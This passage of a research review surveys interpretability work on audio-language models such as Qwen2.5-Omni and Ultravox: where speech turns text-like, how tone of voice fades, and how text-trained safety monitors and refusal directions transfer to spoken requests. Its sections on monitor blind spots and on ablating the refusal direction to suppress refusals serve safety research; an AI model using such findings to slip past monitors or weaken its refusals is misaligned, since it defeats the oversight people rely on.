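| 31 | 20% | 34.2% | 29% | 21.8% |

The lens starts to show text in both models at about layer 20. For a recording that mentions the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the lens on Ultravox gives "the House of Commons in July", which is closer to a paraphrase than a transcript.

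The probe recovers letters as well at the bottom of Qwen2-Audio's language model as at any higher layer, but recovers almost none at the bottom of Ultravox's. Billa infers that most of the transcribing happens in the encoder in Qwen2-Audio and in the language model in Ultravox. If so, a probe for words could work on Qwen2-Audio at layer 0, even though the lens finds nothing there.

Some of this contrast may come from the tools. The probe can output at most one letter per vector, so a connector that shortens the sequence a lot would lower its score whatever the vectors contained. The lens results aren't strictly comparable either, because Billa read only the audio positions in Ultravox but every position in Qwen2-Audio. He also set no baseline for common words, and a lens that repeatedly produced "the" would match most transcripts.

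### Does the model depend on this text?

Billa claims that the models need these text representations to answer. To test this, he used LEACE to erase directions from the hidden states at all nine layers he had probed, and kept erasing while the model wrote its answer. His main "text" condition removed 159 directions that predict the first word of the recording. The other conditions removed directions that predict the sequence of letters or how many times each letter occurs. As a control, he removed 159 random directions. The table gives accuracy for Ultravox, then Qwen2-Audio.

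| What Billa erased | News topic (guessing: about 25%) | Sentiment (about 50%) | Commonsense (about 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.9 / 80.6 | 86.1 / 83.0 | 70.4 / 63.6 |
| First word | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 |
| Letter sequence | 9.0 / 0.0 | 63.8 / 0.0 | 44.9 / 0.0 |
| Letter counts | 5.9 / 20.1 | 19.4 / 35.5 | 19.6 / 6.5 |
| Random directions | 78.9 / 74.0 | 84.6 / 79.5 | 58.6 / 51.0 |

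The zeros for sentiment are too low to support the claim. A model that had lost the words of a review but could still answer "positive" or "negative" would be right about half the time. To score zero, it must either be wrong on every review or, much more likely, fail to give valid answers. Billa edited the same hidden states that the model uses to write its answer, and the directions that predict a spoken word probably overlap with those the model needs to write one.

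The random control doesn't settle this. It shows that removing 159 random directions does limited damage to these tasks, but random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions contain little of what the model is using, while the text directions were chosen because they contain a lot of it. A fairer control would remove directions that change the hidden states by as much but don't predict words. Erasing only at the audio positions and making the model choose between the permitted labels would also help. If the erasure removed only the content, accuracy on sentiment should then fall to about 50 percent and no lower.

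Ultravox's result after erasing the letter sequence is easier to interpret. Accuracy fell to 63.8 percent on sentiment and 44.9 percent on commonsense questions, but both scores were still better than guessing. The model could evidently still answer and had kept some of the content. However, the probe used to choose which directions to erase had recovered few letters from Ultravox, so the erasure can't have removed much of the text.

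Billa also gave the text that the lens decodes from layer 31 of Ultravox to a separate copy of Llama, Ultravox's language model. On news topics, the copy's agreement with Ultravox was 0.94, slightly higher than the Whisper cascade's. On sentiment, agreement was only 0.14, and the copy's accuracy was 51.3 percent, no better than guessing. The copy answered 33.1 percent of commonsense questions correctly, compared with 66.9 percent for Ultravox. The lens can miss a single "not" that changes the sentiment, but a few words such as "football" are enough to identify the topic.

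This test can't show that Ultravox uses the decoded text, even for topics. Layer 31 is at or next to the top of Llama's 32 layers. Attention in each layer uses the output of the layer below, so later positions can't use the final layer's hidden states at the audio positions. The decoded text could therefore have little or no effect on the answer, though it may be a by-product of content in lower layers that could affect it. The shared errors remain the best evidence that Ultravox works from something like a transcript.

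### Speech, then text, then speech again

Interleaved models, which learn from streams of mixed text and speech tokens, have to produce speech tokens. Sternberg and colleagues applied the logit lens to several of these models and, at each layer, separately added up the probabilities of text tokens and speech tokens. For speech input to a model based on Llama 3.2-3B, speech tokens dominate in layers 0 to 2, text tokens from about layer 2 to layer 25, and speech tokens again in layers 26 to 28. For text input, text tokens dominate in every layer.

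The representations become speech-like again in the top layers, much as they do in wav2vec 2.0, and probably for a similar reason. The model has to predict the next speech token, so its top layers must convert the middle layers' output back into sound. A monitor that relied on text-like content in the top layers would find some in Ultravox but very little in this model.

The researchers then checked whether the text found in the middle of the model matches what the speaker said. They used the lens, a linear probe and a "latent lens", which compares a speech hidden state with the model's average hidden states for written words. They counted a word as recovered if it was among the top ten candidates at any layer and any position within the spoken word. The lens recovered 62 percent of words, the latent lens 68 percent and the probe 88 percent. Control words of similar frequency were recovered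 far less often (15 percent for the latent lens and 9 percent for the probe).

Recovery fell to 34 percent under a stricter count, which required the lens to find the word at the word's final position. In 82 percent of the layers where the lens found a word, it did so at only one or two positions, although a typical word spans six. A monitor that read one fixed position per word would therefore miss many words.

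The effect appears with natural as well as synthetic voices. On 2,100 natural recordings, the lens recovered 72 percent of words, the probe 89 percent, and the latent lens only 40 percent.

Words sometimes form gradually in the model as the speaker says them. The lens first shows "pack" for "Pakistan" and "king" for "kingdom", and it can end on the wrong word, as when it shows "line" for "lime". A monitor that reacted to these partial words could raise false alarms.

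The hidden states also contain predictions of what comes next. After a voice says "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the lens decodes "London", though nobody has said it. Across such prompts, the correct answer was among the top ten candidates 42 percent of the time. Text decoded from the middle layers therefore can't be treated as a record of what the user said.

Sternberg and colleagues trained their own versions of the Llama model to find out what produces the effect. It required both interleaved data and a language model already trained on text. The lens recovered 49 percent of words when interleaved data made up a third or two thirds of the training tokens. It recovered 4 percent without interleaved data, and 2 percent with interleaved data but random initial weights. Recovery also fell to 3 percent when the interleaved share rose to five sixths.

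That last result is surprising. The researchers suggest that the model then trains too little on pure speech or pure text. The result may also be a quirk of one training run, since their own copy of the official model recovered 13 percentage points fewer words than the original.

Models with more recoverable words also tended to do better on factual questions asked by voice, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Sternberg and colleagues ran no causal test, so the models may not use this text to recall facts.

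### Similar in the middle, different at the end

Even if speech ends up looking like text inside an audio-language model, the model usually answers spoken questions less accurately than written ones. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* that Qwen2.5-Omni averaged 71.3 percent on two sets of spoken multiple-choice questions and 76.2 percent when the same questions were written. A version of Phi-4-Multimodal averaged 63.2 percent on the spoken questions and 78.4 percent on the written ones.

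Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, looked for the point where the two kinds of input part ways. They gave four models the same questions as speech and as text, matched each stretch of speech to a text token, and compared the layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each input, CKA takes the table of similarities between all pairs of positions, $K$ for speech and $L$ for text, and measures how far the two tables agree:

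$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle HKH,\, HLH\rangle}{\lVert HKH\rVert\,\lVert HLH\rVert}.$$

Here $H$ subtracts the averages. The score is 1 if the positions relate to one another in the same way in both inputs.

Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o each have 28 layers. In the early layers, their representations of speech don't resemble their representations of text at any layer. The similarity rises in the middle layers, where each layer's representation of speech resembles the representations of text in about six neighbouring layers. Differences between the answers to spoken and written problems appear later. Hsu and colleagues used 1,000 reasoning problems to track how far the probability of the right answer exceeded that of the most likely wrong answer in Qwen2.5-Omni. In layers 23 to 28, this margin was 0.14 higher for text on the 233 problems that the model solved only as text, and 0.23 higher for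 speech on the 107 that it solved only as speech.

Some of this is true almost by definition, because a model that gets an answer right will tend to favour it in its last layers. The researchers acknowledge that sorting problems by outcome can show where the inputs diverge but not why. Still, similar activity in the middle layers clearly didn't guarantee the same answer.

The drop in accuracy from text to speech also depends on the task. Qwen2.5-Omni did equally well in speech and text on navigation problems, but on puzzles about who is telling the truth, it scored 89.6 percent in text and 52.0 percent in speech.

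One possible reason is that speech spreads a question over many more positions than text does. In layers 23 to 28 of Qwen2.5-Omni, 90 percent of the final position's attention was spread over about 3.7 times as many positions for speech as for text. Concentrating this attention made the model separate its candidate answers more strongly, but the researchers measured separation regardless of which answer was right. When they sped up the recordings by 20 percent, the model solved 61 of the 178 problems it had previously solved only in writing, but its overall accuracy rose by only 2.2 percentage points.

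Ye, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?*, also examined sequence length. Read speech contains about 3.3 text tokens a second, while Whisper's encoder produces 50 vectors a second. When they varied the rate of speech tokens given to a frozen text model, spoken question answering worked best at about 4.2 tokens a second. Training the speech input to resemble text helped more at a middle layer than at the input or in late layers.

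Audio-language models generally lose less accuracy from text to speech when their hidden states for the two are more similar. In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained eight such models and measured how similar in direction the average hidden states were for spoken and written versions of the same questions. Among models trained through small add-on weights, this similarity accounted for 75 percent of the variation in the accuracy gap, compared with 39 percent among fully retrained models. Many of the data points are checkpoints of the same models, so further training may have improved both similarity and accuracy without one causing the other.

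Xiang and colleagues also found that in deeper layers, speech and text point in more similar directions while the distance between them grows. They interpret the distance as a sign that the model preserves what is specific to each. There may be a simpler reason, because

$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert y\rVert^2 - 2\,\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert\cos\theta.$$

Hidden states tend to get longer as each layer adds to them, so the Euclidean distance between speech and text states can grow without any new difference between speech and text. For example, two vectors of length 10 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are 6.3 apart, while two of length 50 with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are 22.4 apart, even though their directions are closer.

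Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models, rewarding hidden states for speech that resembled those for text at every layer. Qwen2.5-Omni's average score on spoken input rose to 76.8 percent, against 78.6 for text. But they also rewarded correct answers and answers similar in meaning to those for text, so the gain can't be attributed to the similarity reward alone. *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?* (2026) found that relying on internal similarity without also matching the model's outputs to those for text made performance substantially worse. The paper suggests that too much similarity removes information that only speech contains.

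### Why a text-trained monitor may fail on speech

A developer might want to train a probe on written requests, which are cheap to collect, and run it on spoken ones. High similarity between speech and text doesn't guarantee this will work, because measures such as CKA ignore rotation. Suppose written requests have hidden states at (1, 0) if they are dangerous and (−1, 0) if they are harmless, and the same requests in speech lie at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The spoken set is the written set rotated by 90 degrees, so CKA is 1, its maximum. But a probe trained on the text uses only the first number, which is zero for every spoken request.

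Even if spoken and written requests have similar directions, an alert threshold chosen for text could miss most spoken requests or flag them all if their hidden-state vectors are longer or shifted. And if the probe does work in the middle layers, the model may still treat the spoken request differently in later layers, as Qwen2.5-Omni did with the puzzles. The alert would be accurate, but the model might not refuse the request.

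A refusal direction calculated from written requests can also work on spoken ones. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, calculated this direction as the average difference between Qwen2.5-Omni's hidden states for harmful and harmless requests at layer 16. Removing it makes the model less likely to open its reply with a refusal. When the model processed speech, removing the direction calculated from text had 99 percent of the effect of removing the one calculated from speech. When the model processed text, removing the speech direction had 73 percent of the effect of removing the text direction. The two directions were similar but not identical, with a cosine of 0.76.

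This is close to a best case for transfer. Foo and Lee calculated both directions at the last position of the prompt, where the language model has already combined information from the whole request, rather than over the audio itself. The spoken requests were also the written ones read aloud by synthetic voices. When they tested paraphrased recordings, the speech direction kept 75 percent of its effect, so shared wording doesn't fully explain the result. They didn't test human speakers.

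In some other models, speech seems to become less like text. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that audio and text overlap inside Qwen2.5-Omni, but that audio in Audio Flamingo 3 lies far from the region where text training had set the boundary between refusing and complying. The paper attributes this to Audio Flamingo 3's connector. Hsu and colleagues found no band of middle layers in Qwen2-Audio where speech resembles text. *SARSteer* (2025) failed to steer Qwen2-Audio towards safer replies with directions calculated from the model's speech hidden states, and proposes deriving the directions from text instead.

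Tests of whole systems also give mixed results. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) concludes that text safeguards only partly carry over to speech when the danger is in the words. The Gemini models refused harmful requests more often in clean audio than in text, with Gemini 3 Pro reaching 92.1 percent. But even the strongest model leaked far more private information in response to speech than to text.

*OmniGuard* (2025) trained a separate safety model on three of four kinds of input (text, images, video and audio) and found that it worked well on the fourth. Leaving out text made it worse on audio, so written examples seem to help with spoken ones. But OmniGuard is a full model trained to judge safety, and a linear probe on another model's hidden states can adapt much less.

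### The location depends on the design

The table lists results for individual models, including Gemma-4 12B, which Harwath and colleagues studied, and two designs that make the input text-like from the start.

| Model | Design | Where text-like content appears | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox | Encoder, connector, language model | With the lens, from about layer 20, most at 31 | Billa |
| Qwen2-Audio | Encoder, connector, language model | Letters readable from layer 0; with the lens, from about layer 20; no aligned middle band | Billa; Hsu and colleagues |
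| Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o | Encoder, connector, language model | Similar to text in the middle of 28 layers | Hsu and colleagues |
| Interleaved Llama 3.2-3B | Speech tokens and text in one stream | Layers 2 to 25, then speech again | Sternberg and colleagues |
| Gemma-4 12B | No separate encoder | Resembles sentence meaning from layer 10 of 48 | Harwath and colleagues |
| C-Gate | Connector outputs mixtures of text vectors | At the input | *Is Text All You Need?* |
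| TextPro-SLM | Encoder outputs text tokens and a voice vector | Before the language model | Cui and colleagues |

The first three rows describe broadly the same design, but their results differ, partly because of the measures used. Even for Qwen2-Audio alone, there are three different results for where speech becomes text-like. As with speech encoders, expressing layers as a share of depth doesn't solve the problem. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) read concepts at the audio positions in layers about 35 to 80 percent of the way up the model. But the researchers took that range from earlier work on text models, so the result can't show that the range is the best one for speech.

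The layers that most affect refusal also vary between models. Foo and Lee removed the refusal direction from one layer at a time. The effect was largest at layer 17 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni and at layer 20 of 32 in DeSTA2.5-Audio, while in Voxtral it was spread over a broad range of layers.

Builders can also choose the location. The C-Gate connector, described in *Is Text All You Need?* (2026), replaces each frame $t$ of speech with a weighted average of the language model's own token vectors:

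$$h_t = \sum_v w_{t,v}\, e_v, \qquad w_{t,v} \ge 0, \quad \sum_v w_{t,v} = 1.$$

Here $e_v$ is the fixed vector for token $v$. The weights needn't favour the words the speaker said. The model can also recognise emotion from these mixtures, so some of the weight presumably reflects how the words sounded. A monitor that listed the tokens with the largest weights might therefore produce something other than a transcript. *SpeechMapper* (2026) has a similar aim, and trains its connector against the language model's token vectors before attaching it to the model.

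*Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further with TextPro-SLM. In this system, a modified Whisper transcribes the speech and summarises the voice in a single vector, which is placed before the transcript. As in a cascade, an ordinary text monitor could read the words that the language model receives, including any recognition errors, but it would need a separate way to read the voice vector.

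## Where is a spoken request understood, and where is the tone of voice lost?

An audio-language model can turn speech into something close to text and still not use information about who is speaking. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for information about both the words and the speaker in Qwen2.5-Omni and Moonshot's Kimi-Audio. Both contain a language model with 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The speaker's age, gender and emotion were most readable in layers 0 to 6, and the content of the request in layers 7 to 14. The next token of the reply took shape in later layers.

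### Five analyses of the same layers

| Analysis | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voice probe | Whether a linear probe can identify the speaker's age group, gender or emotion | High in layers 0–6, drops at layer 7, ends near chance |
| Intent probe | Whether a linear probe can identify a command in wordings absent from its training | Low in layers 0–6, jumps at layer 7, falls from layer 15 |
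| Opposite commands | Whether recordings with the same intent are more alike than recordings with opposite intents | Difference jumps at layer 7 and stays large until layer 14 |
| Stated age | How similar a request is when the speaker claims to be 6, 7, 29 or 30 | Child and adult ages separate from layer 7, most clearly at layer 14 |
| Logit lens | Whether the model's eventual next token is among the lens's top three | Rises from about layer 21 towards 100 percent |

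Yang and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the audio positions for the first four analyses. For the logit lens, they used the hidden state at the last position, where the model produces its reply.

The opposite commands share most of their words, such as requests to switch the bathroom lights on and off. At each layer $\ell$ the researchers computed

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = C^{(\ell)} - C'^{(\ell)},$$

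where $C$ is the average cosine similarity between recordings with the same intent and $C'$ is the average between recordings with opposite intents. A large difference means that the layer separates the two requests. But a layer that simply represents the words "on" and "off" clearly would also score well. The intent probe has a similar weakness, although new wordings make its task harder. Layers 7 to 14 are therefore where content is most readable, which doesn't prove that the model understands the request there.

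The stated ages allow a more direct comparison between words and voice. In one test, a single synthetic voice read each request after a sentence such as "I'm six years old", and the child and adult versions became less similar from layer 7. A second test dropped that sentence and used a child's voice and an adult's voice for the same request, so only the voice indicated age. These pairs became more similar through the middle layers, 7 to 14.

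### The child-safety test set

Ignoring that a speaker sounds like a child can be dangerous. Yang and colleagues wrote 70 requests, such as how to fix a broken lamp or how many sleeping pills to take, with ten for each of seven topics: electricity, kitchens, heights, fire, pets, medicine and chemicals. Two of the researchers checked that the wording doesn't reveal the speaker's age and that the activity is manageable for an adult but could seriously injure an unsupervised child. Each request has one recording in a synthetic child's voice and one in a synthetic adult's.

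GPT-4.1, a text model from OpenAI, graded the replies. A reply that suited the speaker, such as telling a child to get an adult, scored 1. A general reply scored 0, and a reply suited to the wrong kind of speaker scored −1. Qwen2.5-Omni gave suitable replies to only 5 of the 70 requests from children, and Kimi-Audio to 3.

The researchers then trained LoRA adapters, only in layers 0 to 14, on 9,000 synthetic recordings. The recordings came in pairs with the same words but different speakers, and each had a reply that suited its speaker. Small temporary classifiers at layer 14 also had to identify which trait mattered for the request (age, gender or emotion) and the speaker's age group, gender or emotion. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-Omni replied suitably to 68 of the 70 children's requests and Kimi-Audio to 69, although none of these requests had appeared in training. About 97 percent of replies also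 suited the speaker on 400 recordings split evenly between child and adult voices, so the models hadn't simply begun to treat everyone as a child.

To check the choice of layers, the researchers repeated the training in other ranges of layers, without the temporary classifiers. The table gives average scores on the scale from −1 to 1.

| Layers trained | Qwen2.5-Omni, age | Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion | Kimi-Audio, age | Kimi-Audio, emotion |
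|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.015 | −0.005 | 0.018 |
| 0–6 | 0.925 | 0.348 | 0.920 | 0.460 |
| 7–14 | 0.930 | 0.368 | 0.700 | 0.310 |
| 0–14 | 0.960 | 0.460 | 0.915 | 0.623 |
| 15–27 | 0.745 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| 0–27 | 0.915 | 0.393 | 0.890 | 0.623 |

Training layers 0 to 14 worked at least as well as training all 28, and training only the upper layers worked much worse. Still, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.745 on age when only layers 15 to 27 were trained. Those layers receive only the output of layer 14, so information about the speaker's age must still have been present there, even though the voice probe's accuracy had been falling since layer 7.

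The near-perfect child-safety result probably overstates how well the models would do with real children. The training and test recordings both used synthetic voices from the same list of 11 child speakers, so the models may have learned to recognise those voices. Yang and colleagues tested new voices only for gender, where suitable replies fell from 96.5 percent in both models to 92.0 percent in Qwen2.5-Omni and 68.5 percent in Kimi-Audio.

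### What a recording adds to its words

A model can answer a question about emotion without using the voice if the speaker says "I am so happy". Peng and colleagues therefore measured how much a recording helps beyond its transcript. They tested 19 open models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 13,707 questions from 92 tasks, and compared accuracy with different inputs:

$$S = O - T, \qquad H = AO - A.$$

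Here $O$ is accuracy with the original recording, $T$ with a synthetic voice reading the transcript, $A$ with the written transcript, and $AO$ with the transcript and recording together. Both differences are called recording gains. Quirks of the synthetic voice can distort the first, $S$, and the way a model combines text with audio can distort the second, $H$. A pattern that appears in both is more convincing than a pattern in only one, although both rely on the same automatic transcript.

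| Questions about | Open models: accuracy | $S$ / $H$ | Gemini 3.1 Pro: accuracy | $S$ / $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole recording, such as emotion | 46.7% | 9.8 / 8.0 | 75.3% | 27.7 / 23.8 |
| Places within it, such as stress | 33.5% | 3.1 / 2.7 | 75.4% | 26.4 / 22.6 |

On questions about the words, the average gains from the recordings were close to zero for both the open models and Gemini, as expected. On the other questions, Gemini gained more from the recordings than the open models did, and this difference accounts for roughly half or more of its lead. The open models' weakness is therefore not inherent to spoken input.

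### The utilization gap

Linear probes suggest that much of the missing information reaches the open models. In one test, Peng and colleagues joined two utterances by the same speaker, shifted their pitch in opposite directions, and asked which was higher. A probe at layer 4 of Gemma-4 12B was right 97.9 percent of the time, while the model's answers were right 49.4 percent of the time, no better than guessing. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a probe at layer 2 was right 88.0 percent of the time and the model 54.3 percent. Peng and colleagues call this difference between probe and model accuracy the utilization gap.

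The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled examples and was given the boundaries between utterances. Part of the gap arises because pitch information becomes harder to read in later layers, but the model also fails to use other information that remains. For example, at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Omni, a probe identified the drawn-out word 96.2 percent of the time, while the model answered correctly 37.1 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing.

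To narrow the gap, the researchers trained adapters where several properties become harder to read: layers 10 to 25 in Gemma-4 12B and layers 2 to 11 in Qwen2.5-Omni. They also wanted to preserve the models' answers about spoken content, so they added 16,000 questions on which the trained model had to stay close to the original:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + 16\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

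The first term penalises wrong answers about sound. The second penalises changes from the model's original token probabilities on the content questions. Without the second term, accuracy on questions about words fell by 10.5 points in Gemma-4 12B and 5.6 points in Qwen2.5-Omni. With it, accuracy stayed within one point of the original in both models.

Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy rose from 56.7 to 69.5 percent on questions about the whole recording. On questions about places within the recording, it rose from 34.0 to 78.4 percent, slightly above Gemini. Training layers 12 to 21 instead gave about two thirds of the gain on questions about places, and training layers 18 to 27 gave less than half.

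Most of the improvement seems to come from better use of information the models already had. Across 11 tasks, the models' answers improved by about 27 points on average, while the probes' accuracy at the last layer improved by 6.7 points in Gemma-4 12B and 11.0 in Qwen2.5-Omni. But the training questions matched the format of many test questions. Results were weak on seven tasks with no matching training format, which tested emotion and sarcasm in conversation, two of the properties a safety team might care about most. On those tasks, Qwen2.5-Omni improved by 4.3 points and Gemma-4 12B got worse by 4.1.

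### Why the decline appears at different depths

In Qwen2.5-Omni, Yang and colleagues place the drop at layer 7, while Peng and colleagues describe a decline across layers 2 to 11. Both number the layers from 0, so the numbering doesn't explain the difference.

Yang and colleagues tested age, gender and emotion, whereas Peng and colleagues list accent, background scene, pitch, loudness and the stressed word as declining in Qwen2.5-Omni. Different properties could plausibly fade at different depths. In *What Do Speech Foundation Models Not Learn About Speech?*, Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2024) had already found that different layers suited different tasks in several speech models.

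The recordings also differed in difficulty. Yang and colleagues used synthetic voices with strong contrasts, such as a child against an adult, or a voice generated to sound "very angry". Some of the pitch differences in Peng and colleagues' recordings were only 1.5 semitones. A probe can stay accurate on strong contrasts after subtler cues have started to fade. Yang and colleagues' probes also averaged over the whole recording, while Peng and colleagues' compared the averages of two segments when testing pitch or loudness. Running both sets of recordings through both kinds of probe would show which difference matters most.

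The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Layer 7 lies within the range from 2 to 11, and the accuracy that Yang and colleagues measured kept falling past layer 7. Both groups also got better results from training the lower or middle layers than the upper ones.

### Information that moves to the prompt

Both groups trained their voice probes on the audio positions, so a falling score may mean only that the information has moved to the positions of the written prompt.

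Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, examined models' activations at the position just before the answer, using recordings in which the tone varied but the words stayed the same or nearly so. The logit lens on a late layer distinguished the tones in 8 of 11 combinations of model and test. For four emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni, a linear probe recovered 1.56 of the 2 bits needed to identify the emotion with certainty. The model's answers used only part of this information. They closed 48 percent of the gap between its scores with a plain transcript and with a transcript that named the emotion. On a second collection of emotional speech, the lens did little better than chance for this model, so late layers don't always contain a clear signal.

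Peng and Nuchged also pushed the hidden state at that position towards one kind of tone:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha(\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}),$$

where $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the average hidden states for, say, angry and neutral speech. With a strong enough push, Qwen2.5-Omni classified every angry recording as angry, compared with 37 percent before. Strong pushes also made the models misclassify some recordings of the opposite kind. The information at that position can therefore influence the answer, but the method biases the model towards one answer and doesn't make it more discerning.

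In these tests, the prompt asked about the tone. People rarely ask an assistant whether the speaker sounds angry in ordinary conversation, and without that question the model may not carry information about tone to the last position. A monitor that reads from the last position would need to be tested on ordinary requests.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct or Mediated?*, tested how information travels from the audio to the answer by blocking attention between groups of positions, five layers at a time. In four models, transcription generally worsened most when the answer couldn't draw directly on the audio. Responses to questions about the audio usually worsened more when the researchers blocked the path from audio to prompt or from prompt to answer. The audio-to-prompt path tended to matter in earlier layers and the prompt-to-answer path in later ones.

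A model can hold information about spoken commands at its prompt positions and still answer questions about them incorrectly. All four models recognised single spoken commands at least 94 percent of the time. When Zhang and colleagues joined two commands and asked what they were, in which order they came, or where one occurred, three of the models scored between 41 and 56 percent. Probes at the prompt positions in those three models could still identify each command 81 to 87 percent of the time. If the probes' errors are independent, they would get both commands right about 65 to 75 percent of the time. Some of the gap therefore exists because the questions are harder than the probes' task, but probably not all of it.

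### Faded or unused?

Some benchmarks, such as *SonicBench* (2026), include questions that require the model to compare two clips. *VocalGrad* (Ryu and Yanaka, 2026) uses a simpler task. One property of a short recording, such as its pitch or background noise, changes gradually or abruptly, and the listener has to say whether it increases or decreases. People were right 94.4 percent of the time. The best of five models, Kimi-Audio, averaged 51.8 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent.

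Probes on the last layer still detected changes in volume and noise almost perfectly, but were less accurate on properties such as pitch and speaking speed. Ryu and Yanaka retrained only Kimi-Audio's output step, which turns the last hidden state into token scores. The model's accuracy rose to 88.2 percent on volume and 98.6 percent on noise, but only to 57.0 percent on pitch. Training all layers raised accuracy on pitch to 98.7 percent. So the output step was the main obstacle for volume and noise, while pitch required changes in earlier layers.

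Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Sound Go?*, attribute more of the problem to the output step in general. They built several audio-language models around the text model Qwen3.5-4B and found that acoustic information stayed readable up to the last layer. On one set of musical sounds, a probe was 83 points more accurate than the model's multiple-choice answers. Retraining only the output weights for the answer letters raised accuracy by 30 to 42 points on average.

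This experiment is less independent of the probes than it seems. The output weights act as a linear classifier on the last hidden state, so retraining them on a task is nearly the same as training a probe. The models' poor scores on music may also partly reflect a lack of training on music, since they had trained on transcription, sound descriptions and emotion.

### When tone and words disagree

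A speaker's tone can contradict their words, as when someone in distress says "I am fine" or a sarcastic speaker offers thanks in an angry voice. In *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026) made 77,559 synthetic recordings that combine five tones of voice with positive, neutral or negative sentences. They asked four models to report the tone and the sentiment of the words separately. Audio Flamingo 3 got both right for 44 percent of positive sentences in an angry voice but only 2 percent of those in a sad voice. None of the models got both right for any positive sentence in a disgusted voice.

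In the three open models, probes identified tone less accurately in deeper layers, but identified the sentiment of the words more accurately. Accuracy on tone fell from about 75 percent in the speech encoder to about 67 percent in the last layer of Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, and 59 percent in Qwen2-Audio. Accuracy on sentiment rose above 85 percent. Guessing among five tones would be right about 20 percent of the time, so the last layer still contained much of the information about tone. Yang and colleagues found a steeper decline in Kimi-Audio, but they used only 100 recordings per category. Chen and colleagues had more than 65,000 recordings in their training set, and a probe trained on more examples can detect a weaker signal.

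After fine-tuning on these recordings, the models got both parts right in about 68 percent of answers, up from between 21 and 32 percent. They identified the intended tone 75 to 78 percent of the time, but the majority view of three human listeners matched it in only 64.6 percent of a sample of 150 recordings. The models may have learned traces of the speech synthesiser that people don't notice. On other recordings, accuracy on tone rose by 5.5 points in Qwen2-Audio and 1.3 in Audio Flamingo 3, but fell by 3.5 in Kimi-Audio.

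Written text can also compete with the voice. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) tests six models on 3,594 conflicts involving emotion, speaker identity, and sarcasm or pacing. Its attempts to strengthen the audio pathway, including one that copies later hidden states back into earlier layers, failed to restore answers based on the sound. The copying method also failed on conflicts over words, which other researchers had developed it to resolve, so its failure on tone is weak evidence about why text dominates.

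*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) tested seven models on real pain instead of acted or synthetic emotion. The recordings came from 51 people who held a hand in near-freezing or warm water, read out neutral sentences and rated their pain aloud. The models detected pain in the neutral sentences no better than chance, but they were right 89 to 99.7 percent of the time when the speakers stated their rating.

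In Qwen2.5-Omni, the best probe, at the first block of the speech encoder, detected pain in the neutral sentences 74.1 percent of the time. Accuracy declined from there through the encoder and the language model. Some of the loss therefore happens before layer 0 of the language model, so probes that start there, like those of Yang and colleagues, would miss it. Adding measurements of the voice to the prompt as text made the models up to 32 points better at picking which of two recordings by the same speaker expressed more pain.

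Asking the model directly is not a reliable alternative to a probe. Most of the seven models answered "no pain" for almost every neutral sentence, while OpenAI's gpt-realtime reported pain in 85 percent of the recordings that contained none.

### Reading tone and content together

A monitor that reads the audio positions in layers 7 to 14 of Qwen2.5-Omni would pick up the request most clearly, but it could miss a child's voice or a frightened tone. The first few layers of the language model are a better place to start for those, and the speech encoder is better for signs as faint as pain. The monitor would then have to combine the request with the signs from the voice, because a question about fixing a lamp and a child's voice are each harmless, but a child asking how to fix a lamp calls for a different reply.

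Sarcasm is harder to detect because it depends on how the tone relates to the words. An alarm could compare an early reading of the tone with a later reading of the sentiment and look for mismatches, such as thanks spoken angrily. It would need testing on natural conversation, where the tone is often less obvious than in acted or synthetic speech.

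## Which parts of the brain match which layers?

People also process speech in stages. When someone hears "turn off the heating", the signal passes from the ear through several brain areas before the listener grasps the request. Neuroscientists have used the hidden states of speech models, one layer at a time, to predict recordings from these areas. Early layers tend to fit the areas that sound reaches first, and deeper layers tend to fit areas it reaches later. But this is only a loose pattern, and individual recording sites often don't follow it.

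### From the ear to the language areas

The inner ear turns sound into electrical signals, which the auditory nerve carries to the brainstem. The signals then pass through two relays, first the inferior colliculus in the midbrain and then the thalamus. The main route continues to the primary auditory cortex. This small area lies on Heschl's gyrus, a ridge on the upper surface of the temporal lobe, hidden in a deep fold. Sites there tend to respond to narrow ranges of frequency.

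The superior temporal gyrus runs along the outer side of the temporal lobe, next to that fold. It is part of the non-primary auditory cortex, and sites in it respond to features such as classes of speech sound, changes in pitch and the start of a sentence. The wider language areas beyond it include Broca's area, towards the front of the brain, and the angular gyrus and precuneus, further back, which neuroscientists associate with meaning.

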